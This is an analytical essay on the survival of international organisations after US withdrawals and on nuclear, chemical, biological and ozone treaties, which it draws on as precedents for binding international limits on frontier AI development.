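The great settlements are too few to analyse statistically, but governments have also founded hundreds of lesser organisations, many of which have lost members or closed. Since 2018, several political scientists have compiled data on what happened to them.

### How international organisations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. Of these, 218 (39 percent) no longer existed by 2015. They had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had died within twenty. This is hard to reconcile with the common assumption, which Keohane shared, that such organisations tend to evolve and seldom die.

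The death rate overstates how many organisations disappeared entirely, because it includes many that were replaced or absorbed. Sixty-one had a successor, and 40 merged with another body. The League of Nations counts as a death, although the UN took over several of its functions. The other 117, about 21 percent of all the organisations studied, had no formal successor. Governments dissolved 58 of these, and 48 became inactive.

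International organisations died most often around the world wars. Those with worldwide membership or broad tasks lasted longer than regional or narrow ones. Technical and scientific bodies did better than average, while security bodies did worse and tended not to be replaced when they died in a geopolitical upheaval. A limit on frontier AI would probably resemble the work of security bodies more closely, whereas shared testing methods would resemble technical work. Size and prominence also seem to help. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a considerably lower rate than among minor ones.

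An organisation can also keep its offices open and achieve very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied 70 organisations from 1948 to 2013, all of which had promised their members freer trade. Gray estimated how much the members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past. She counted an organisation as alive if it still met and its members traded at least that much, and as a "zombie" if it still met but they traded less. About 52 percent were alive, nearly 38 percent zombies and about 10 percent dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went eighteen years without a full meeting before 2012.

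Trade is a crude test of whether an organisation is doing anything. The West African bloc ECOWAS never achieved much on trade, but Gray notes that it became an effective peacekeeper. In a later policy brief for the UN University, she instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. Even allowing for the crude test, more than a third of these organisations existed without doing what their founders had wanted, so survival should not be treated as success.

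Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, looked for traits that help organisations survive, using a sample of 150 from 1815 to 2014. Staff numbers mattered most. In their models, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff had a risk of death between three-quarters and nine-tenths lower than a smaller one. Shifts in power among members, wars between them, and treaty clauses allowing amendment and withdrawal had no detectable effect.

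The result on power counts against realists such as Gilpin. The result on staff is less certain than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They coded a secretariat as small when older reference works gave no sign that it was large, so an obscure organisation that died long ago could be coded as small even if it had a large staff. They also accept that major powers may invest most in the organisations they value, in which case a large staff could be a sign of the support that keeps an organisation alive.

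### What happens when a member leaves

States rarely leave international organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. Governments carry out about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave return later. Those that leave usually disagree with other members over policy and are often losing power, which gives them a reason to force a renegotiation while they still have some leverage. Nationalist and populist governments have not been systematically more likely to leave.

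The United States fits only part of this description, because its policies have moved away from those of other countries but its power has hardly declined. Its record at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, does fit the pattern of return. It announced its exit in 1983, rejoined in 2003 and left again in 2018. It rejoined in 2023, partly because it did not want China to gain influence in its absence. Its third withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

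An earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024), followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. Of these, 136 died, not counting those that another organisation replaced or absorbed. A typical withdrawal made no clear difference to the risk of death, even when several states left together. A founding member's departure raised the risk in the following year about fivefold, though that estimate is very imprecise. Only about 0.7 percent of organisations die in a given year, so most would survive the next year even at five times the usual risk.

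They also found that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes the order can outlast American leadership, but it is probably the least reliable. Taken literally, the estimate means that such an exit reduces an organisation's risk of death in the following year to almost exactly zero. Models of this kind usually give such a result when no deaths followed the event. The study has 100 withdrawals by powerful states, so one would expect fewer than one death in the following year even at the normal rate.

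Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, five eventually ceased to exist, compared with about a quarter of the whole sample. The lower rate may simply be because powerful states belong to larger and sturdier organisations. The study also links survival to the departed state's return, but this is hard to interpret because a state can only return to an organisation that still exists.

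Very few of these cases resemble the loss of a founding great power. The study counted a state as powerful if it was in the top fifth of economies or among the three largest in the organisation, which includes Australia and could include a poor country in a small regional body. It tested the effects of founding status and economic power separately, with no estimate for states that had both. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, including ones for coffee, rubber and world's fairs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of the twelve died, but elsewhere they list the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982, among the deaths. The League of Nations may be the nearest parallel. It lost Japan and Italy, both founding great powers, in the 1930s, and its membership had fallen from a peak of 58 to 23 by the time it dissolved.

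The collapse of two commodity organisations is more relevant to AI than the averages. The International Bauxite Association collapsed in the 1990s after Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced it would leave. The tin council tried to keep up the price of tin, but new technology reduced demand and producers outside the council oversupplied the market. In both cases, members tried to control something that outsiders could supply. The exits were not the only cause, because governments were also losing faith in managed prices. Still, the American share of frontier AI is much larger than Australia's share of bauxite, and if the United States stayed out of an AI limit, it could supply what the members were trying to restrict.

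### Trade

Since 2017 the United States has left or blocked enough institutions that we can study what happens to them afterward. These cases are only loosely natural experiments, because Washington chose which institutions to oppose. The outcome in each case depends on whether the rules survived, whether anyone replaced the American money and staff, and whether the rules still constrained the United States.

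Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, before it had taken effect. The treaty needed ratification by states with 85 percent of the signatories' combined economic output, which was impossible without the United States, so the other eleven signed a new treaty in March 2018. They suspended 22 provisions of the original, many of them rules on patents and copyright that American negotiators had wanted. The new treaty took effect that December, and Britain joined in December 2024. The members take turns chairing it and have no large secretariat, so the American exit left almost no gap in money or staff.

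The pact did put some pressure on the United States, but only enough to produce a side deal. Japan began to charge lower tariffs on beef from Australia and Canada than on American beef. Washington solved this in 2019 with a separate agreement with Tokyo, which gave American farmers similar access without committing the United States to the rest of the pact.

The United States stayed in the World Trade Organization but blocked the appointment of judges to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Members appoint these judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The court normally has seven judges and needs three for each case, but by the end of 2019 it had one. A government that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it, because the court cannot hear the case. The United States did this in January 2023, a month after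 WTO panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

In 2020 the European Union, China and some other WTO members agreed to take appeals between themselves to arbitration, under an existing WTO rule. They chose a pool of ten arbitrators. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, while the United States stayed out. The arbitrators have decided few cases. One concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe, and another, in 2025, went largely against China in a patent dispute with the European Union.

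This is a fair example of Snidal's argument that a small group can replace a hegemon. China's membership also matters for AI, because Beijing accepted binding rulings from a body that Washington neither led nor supported. The stakes were modest, though, and each member gained a reliable way to enforce trade rules against the others. The substitute body doesn't help a country bringing a case against the United States.

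### Climate and health

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has survived two American departures, the first from November 2020 to February 2021 and the second beginning in January 2026. The agreement is easy to sustain because each government chooses its own target for cutting emissions. Governments must submit a target and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to reach the target. Leaving therefore freed the United States from few legal constraints.

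The loss of money was more serious. In January 2025 Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, promised that his foundation and other donors would cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, a small sum compared with climate aid. The Trump administration also cancelled about $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt, and no single donor has replaced that money. The negotiations continue with difficulty, and Eco-Business' *Asia urged to put own interests, not geopolitics, first* describes the 2026 summit, COP31, as having ended in an impasse.

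The World Health Organization (WHO) lost its largest donor when the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had supplied somewhat less than a fifth of the WHO's funds. In May 2025 the other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent, and China promised $500 million over five years. Even so, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and said in late 2025 that it would lose roughly a quarter of its staff.

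WHO still has thousands of employees, so on Debre and Dijkstra's evidence it is unlikely to cease to exist. An older case suggests it can recover. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe, it cut staff and reorganised. These reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries followed over the next five years. Reforms that save an organisation after one departure may not keep its other members for long.

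On 20 May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations, WHO's members adopted a major new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such a broad treaty might not have been possible if the United States had stayed. That seems only partly right. Negotiations began in 2022, and the Biden administration took part for almost three years, so the American exit could have helped the others finish the text but cannot explain most of it.

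The Pandemic Agreement is not in force because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and about access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Members missed their original deadline of May 2026, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In June 2026, an open letter published by WHO asked the leaders of the G7, the G20, the BRICS group and all other nations to help finish the work. Poorer countries want firm promises of vaccines in return for their samples, and richer ones have been reluctant to give them. The United States did not cause this disagreement, which has continued since its departure.

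### The shipping plan

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for ships, approved a plan in April 2025 to put a price on emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), ships would have had to reduce the emissions intensity of their fuel under a two-tier system of targets. Those that missed the targets would have bought "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far they fell short. The proceeds would have gone into a fund to help developing countries run cleaner ships.

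The members still had to adopt the plan formally. Before they met in October 2025, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and trade penalties. Delegates then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. A clear majority had approved the draft six months earlier, so the pressure probably changed some governments' votes, although several oil producers had opposed the plan from the start.

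The delay has lasted more than a year. In September 2026 the plan survived another round of talks mostly intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). A working group then failed to agree on a text before the main meeting opened on 30 November. Several delegations argued that compulsory payments were outside the scope of the treaty that the plan would amend (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). The IMO used the day it had reserved for a vote to hold further talks.

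Members ended those talks on 4 December without adopting the plan, though most still supported it, including the European Union, China, Brazil and the small island states. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames the delay on a handful of countries. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision could make it harder to write the detailed regulations and set up verification. The United States had proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead of a compulsory price.

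Members did agree on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. It replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would split later, and it doesn't yet specify the numbers. Under one option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, companies could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that firms could then earn a return for missing their targets. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, with compliance starting in 2030. Tonga has warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes.

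The IMO did not need to replace American money, because its members pay dues mostly according to the size of their merchant fleets, and the American fleet is small. But the plan's supporters lacked protection from American retaliation. A country that depends on exports to the United States has a strong reason to value those exports above a shipping rule, even one it supports.

### The January 2026 withdrawals

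In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). On 7 January 2026 he announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system.

The number is unprecedented, but the break is smaller than it suggests. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' count, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those are on the list. They include groups for tropical timber, for lead and zinc, and for the preservation of cultural property. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions and funds. Some of the UN bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States cannot withdraw from them. It is keeping its Security Council veto and its leading position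 at the World Bank.

The main exception is the UN climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. It requires a year's notice, so the American exit cannot take effect before January 2027. Many other organisations require six months to a year's notice, and a government can change its mind in that time. The United States did so in Trump's first term, when it threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union but stayed after winning lower costs.

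It is too early to judge how these bodies will manage. The American administration left mostly weak organisations that worked on development, the environment or gender, where it disliked the policies and had little influence. If it had mainly wanted to escape binding rules, it would have started with stronger organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find a similar pattern over the past century, in which states were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than others.

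### Do the rules still bind the absent power?

The table scores each case on its position in early December 2026.

| Case | Did the rules survive? | Who replaced the money and staff? | Did the rules constrain the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific trade pact | Yes, without 22 provisions | Little to replace | No, though its farmers lost ground until 2019 |
| WTO appeals | Only among members of the substitute | Those members, with ten arbitrators | No, because it can appeal any ruling it loses |
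| Paris Agreement | Yes | Donors for the secretariat, nobody for most of the aid | Very little, even as a member |
| WHO | Yes, with smaller programmes | Other members, in part | No |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted, but not in force | Too early to say | No |
| Shipping plan | Never adopted | Little to replace | No |
| The 66 bodies | Too early to say | Mostly unclear | Few had binding rules |

No rule in these cases firmly constrained the United States after it left or turned against the rule. Where it withdrew, this is partly true by definition, since a state that leaves a treaty is usually free of its obligations. The WTO and the IMO are better tests because the United States remains a member of both. It still has legal duties at the WTO, but it has disabled the court that could enforce them. At the IMO, it helped stop a rule before it became binding.

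Rules lasted best where the remaining members could enjoy the benefits among themselves, as with lower tariffs under the Pacific trade pact, or where the obligations were light, as in the Paris Agreement. They did worse where members needed American money. The shipping plan would have spread its costs across an industry whose owners can choose where to register their ships, so its supporters were unwilling to go ahead without a rule that applied to everyone.

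Shipping also suggests how a rule could reach a state that rejects it. Ships have to enter foreign ports, where governments can inspect them and turn them away, so an adopted plan could have affected vessels carrying American trade even if the United States opposed it. That may be one reason the United States fought the plan so hard instead of ignoring it. Governments could similarly use access to their markets to regulate AI, by refusing to let companies sell models that had not passed certain tests. This would give American firms a reason to test what they sell abroad, but it would do much less about a dangerous system that a company trained and used only at home.

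The United States did more damage by staying and blocking than by leaving. The Pacific countries had a new treaty fourteen months after it left, while the WTO's appeals court has been unable to work for seven years. Anyone designing an AI agreement therefore faces a difficult choice about voting rules. If every member can block a decision, Washington and Beijing have less to fear from joining, but either can paralyse the agreement later. Majority voting removes that veto, but in October 2025 the United States showed that it could still put pressure on the majority by threatening countries that were about to vote against it.

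## How binding rules on dangerous technologies were made before AI

Governments have argued about vetoes over dangerous technology since 1946, when the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union refused the terms. Later treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on the gases that destroy the ozone layer, are the nearest precedents for a binding limit on AI. The liberal order contributed to some of them, but the weapons treaties were mostly bargains between adversaries, because Washington negotiated them with Moscow, which was outside its alliances and markets.

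### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority produced the most detailed American plan for controlling atomic energy. The committee's advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could stop a government from diverting civilian fuel to bombs. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and run every plant with a military use. Any national mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

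*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI. In its account, the advisers planned for failure by having the authority spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases once the authority existed. The advisers also relied on a technical fix that did not work out. They hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium so that the fuel would run a reactor but be very hard to use in a bomb.

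President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Baruch kept the international authority but left most mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters.

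Baruch's terms began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away once it had the survey results. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. All states would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, which would have affected only the United States' stocks, since no other country had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise the agreement, with its permanent members keeping their veto.

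Baruch made the veto his main issue, which several Americans thought was a mistake. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even with war, however the Security Council voted. That seems right, and it would apply equally to an AI treaty, since no voting rule can make it safe to punish a superpower. Wallace thought the sequence was the real problem. Moscow could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its research and its uranium, and Baruch wanted it to reveal both before he decided whether to continue.

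A fairer sequence might not have helped. The historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe Stalin was unlikely to accept international control in any form. After August 1945 he was committed to a Soviet bomb, didn't want foreign inspectors in the country, and seems not to have feared an arms race. The Soviet government also saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, according to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope of an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda. That December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

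American officials also misjudged their lead. Two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials preferred the view of Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, who compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. A government that expects a long lead has little reason to accept limits. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one. The two countries' combined arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

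Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. They think rough equality of power is one of the few changes that might have helped, since equal sides can more easily find a symmetrical bargain. They acknowledge that this is a single case, but later history fits their point about equality. The superpowers agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and satellites let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory. Zaidi and Dafoe also find, more hopefully, that an idea as radical as international ownership could become official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

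### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

Twenty years later, the superpowers both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. France, which had its own weapons, had left NATO's military command in 1966, and China, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, was openly hostile to Moscow. The Soviet Union was especially afraid of a West German bomb. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature the following year.

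Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the nuclear non-proliferation regime to a cartel, in which competitors cooperate to keep others out of the market. They argue that widespread non-proliferation is possible only if the superpowers collude to coerce the states that resist. If each superpower had shielded its own clients, a government under pressure from one could have turned to the other. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers could sustain it only if most countries complied voluntarily, so they had to offer those countries a bargain worth accepting.

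Under that bargain, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each state also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons because they had tested before 1967.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, compare a country's nuclear material with its records and use seals and cameras to detect diversion between visits. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept these inspections. West Germany, Japan and others worried that this exemption would put their civilian industries at a disadvantage, so in December 1967 the United States offered to let inspectors into its civilian plants. Inspectors at first concentrated on sites that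 governments had declared, and they didn't discover a large secret programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

The superpowers sometimes colluded by sharing intelligence. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. An American satellite confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa still built several bombs in secret, but it later dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

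More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. Coe and Vaynman use data on how the superpowers responded to defiant states to argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty regime substantially reduced the spread of these weapons. Earlier studies had found a smaller effect. The size of the reduction is hard to establish, because countries that didn't want the bomb were the most willing to sign. American alliances also helped. Jervis said that West Germany, for example, had less need for its own nuclear weapons because NATO protected it. The liberal order therefore made the treaty easier for some states to accept, although the treaty would not have worked without the Soviet Union.

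The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained other countries far more than it restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, which led its drafting and whose combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to keep everyone else from obtaining the most capable AI. That would probably be easier than limiting themselves, but it would not reduce the risks from their own systems.

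### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

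The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but had no right to visit the site, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

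Inspections might have missed the Soviet program, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a dangerous culture fits in a small flask. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection protocol that other members had negotiated, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American biotechnology companies. The problem is real, and AI companies could make the same complaint. But without inspections, members relied almost entirely on defectors and espionage to detect violations.

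The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has an inspectorate in The Hague. Members must declare their stocks and let inspectors watch their destruction. Inspectors also make routine visits to civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. After Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted challenge inspections in 1987, the Americans who had proposed them began to worry about their own secrets. The compromise, called "managed access", lets a host cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers before the inspectors come in.

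The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined it. American chemical companies, which had helped shape the inspection rules, lobbied the Senate to ratify it so that they wouldn't lose foreign customers. The Senate did so in April 1997, a few days before the convention took effect.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, including the arsenals of both Cold War superpowers, and inspectors verified the destruction of the last of them in 2023. Enforcement has been much weaker. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. In the convention's first twenty-five years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. Inspectors could verify what governments agreed to give up, but they couldn't force a government with a Security Council veto, or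 one protected by a veto, to stop cheating.

The last negotiations on the chemical treaty coincided with the end of the Cold War, a more favourable time for the liberal order than when the biological treaty was negotiated. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Both had large quantities of ageing weapons that they no longer much wanted, as one would expect from Jervis's account of neglected chemical weapons.

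### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of American leadership is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the gases that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it roughly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore fit hegemonic stability theory, in which one large country benefits enough to justify the whole cost.

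DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also began to support international limits in 1986. It expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway, didn't want foreign competitors to escape the rules, and had the resources to develop substitutes. A company in that position can lose less from a worldwide rule than from a national one. The same may be true of an AI developer that expects its own government to regulate it.

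Other countries still had reason to free-ride, so the negotiators banned trade with countries outside the agreement in CFCs and some products containing them. In the earlier example of ten states, where a contribution took 10 units from the contributor and gave each state 3, joining always left a state 7 units worse off than staying out. If a trade ban makes an outsider lose more than 7 units, joining becomes the better option. The ban also hurts outsiders more as membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with. Poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

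Two other features of the protocol would be useful in an AI agreement. If members can't agree by consensus to tighten the limit on a gas already on the list, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The decision binds every member without new ratifications. Scientists can also check the results by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. No comparable outside measurement can show what an AI system in a data centre can do.

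### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, and let each inspect the other's forces and receive regular data on them. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. Most of the verification had already ended by the time the treaty and its legal caps expired in February 2026.

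Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits voluntarily for another year if the United States did the same. Shortly after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August the two governments were not talking, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that also included China. Russian state media reported that Russia's envoy in Geneva had said the United States was preparing to put stored warheads back into service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). That is the Russian account, and Moscow has an interest in blaming Washington. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks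 on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' decisions (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. However, Xi's published remarks left out his government's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. He also said that he and Xi had agreed that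 guardrails on AI were good.

The nuclear powers have decades of practice at counting warheads, but they have failed to replace the treaty, mainly because a third country is catching up and the three disagree about whether a limit should freeze the present gap or close it. AI is a little simpler in this respect, because the leading developers are concentrated in two countries. But if the United States insists on keeping its lead and China insists on equality, they will have much the same disagreement.

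The NPT is still in force, but its members have failed to agree on a final text at three consecutive review conferences, most recently the one that ended on 22 May 2026. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iran objected to the removal of earlier language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

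Analysts disagree about how much the dispute over Iran explains the conference's failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that the draft was already inadequate. Wan's explanation is more convincing. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers removed language calling on them to start disarmament negotiations, and even milder requests for transparency. That left the other members with little of what the treaty promises them in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Chatham House also suggests that, even without the dispute over Iran, the conference might have failed over North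 Korea's weapons programme or the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

Failed review conferences don't cancel anyone's obligations, and no country has left the treaty over them. Still, the contrast with the Cold War is discouraging. Chatham House notes that at the 1985 review, with nuclear arsenals close to their peak, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus. They were no friendlier than Washington and Moscow are now, but both still wanted to keep nuclear weapons limited to the few states that had them.

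### Comparing the cases

| Rule | Who led | Were the leading powers rivals? | Verification | Benefit to other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | United States | Yes | International ownership and inspection | Civilian nuclear energy |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union | Yes | Inspectors, but not required in the five nuclear-weapon states | Civilian technology, safer neighbours, a promise of disarmament |
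| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Britain and Soviet Union | Yes | None | An equal ban |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | United States | Yes, but not over CFCs | Reported data and air measurements | Ozone protection, trade and aid |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | United States and Soviet Union, then many states | Less than before | Inspectors in military and civilian plants | An equal ban and access to chemical trade |
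| New START, 2010 | United States and Russia | Yes | Inspections, data and satellites | Little directly |

Rival powers agreed to binding limits, and the liberal order was not necessary for them to do so. Access to its markets helped greatly in widening the membership of the Montreal Protocol and the chemical treaty, because countries that stayed out risked losing trade, but it did not make the Soviet Union honest about anthrax. The leading powers gave up little that they still valued. The NPT let them keep their nuclear weapons, they had limited use for chemical weapons, and the United States expected to gain from the CFC limits even if it acted alone.

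### Where AI differs

Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that international organisations are often ill-suited to having private firms participate directly. Treaties can still reach private companies through national laws, as the chemical treaty and the Montreal Protocol did. But those companies could give up the forbidden product and stay in business, while a cap on the most capable models would affect the product on which leading AI companies have staked their future.

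Trained models are harder to account for than nuclear materials because they can be copied. Nuclear technology depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials such as uranium, which inspectors can look for and weigh. A government can let inspectors watch it delete one copy of a model's files, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. Proposals for AI verification therefore concentrate on the chips and data centres that developers need to train large models. Managed access, which lets a site log off its computers during an inspection, would not transfer easily to data centres, because logging off would hide what the inspectors had come to see.

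A missile that the parties counted in 2011 was much the same weapon ten years later, but an AI threshold would need frequent revision because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is the best precedent for such revision, though the United States and China may hesitate to let a majority of other countries tighten limits on their leading industry.

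The civilian value of AI is also much larger. In 1946 nobody knew whether nuclear energy would ever be profitable, but the Acheson–Lilienthal advisers still badly wanted a reactor fuel that couldn't be used in bombs. AI has no reliable equivalent, since the ability that lets a model repair a flaw in a bank's software can also help an attacker find it. A broad limit would therefore significantly hold back its members' medicine, science and ordinary business, and a narrow one would be hard to define.

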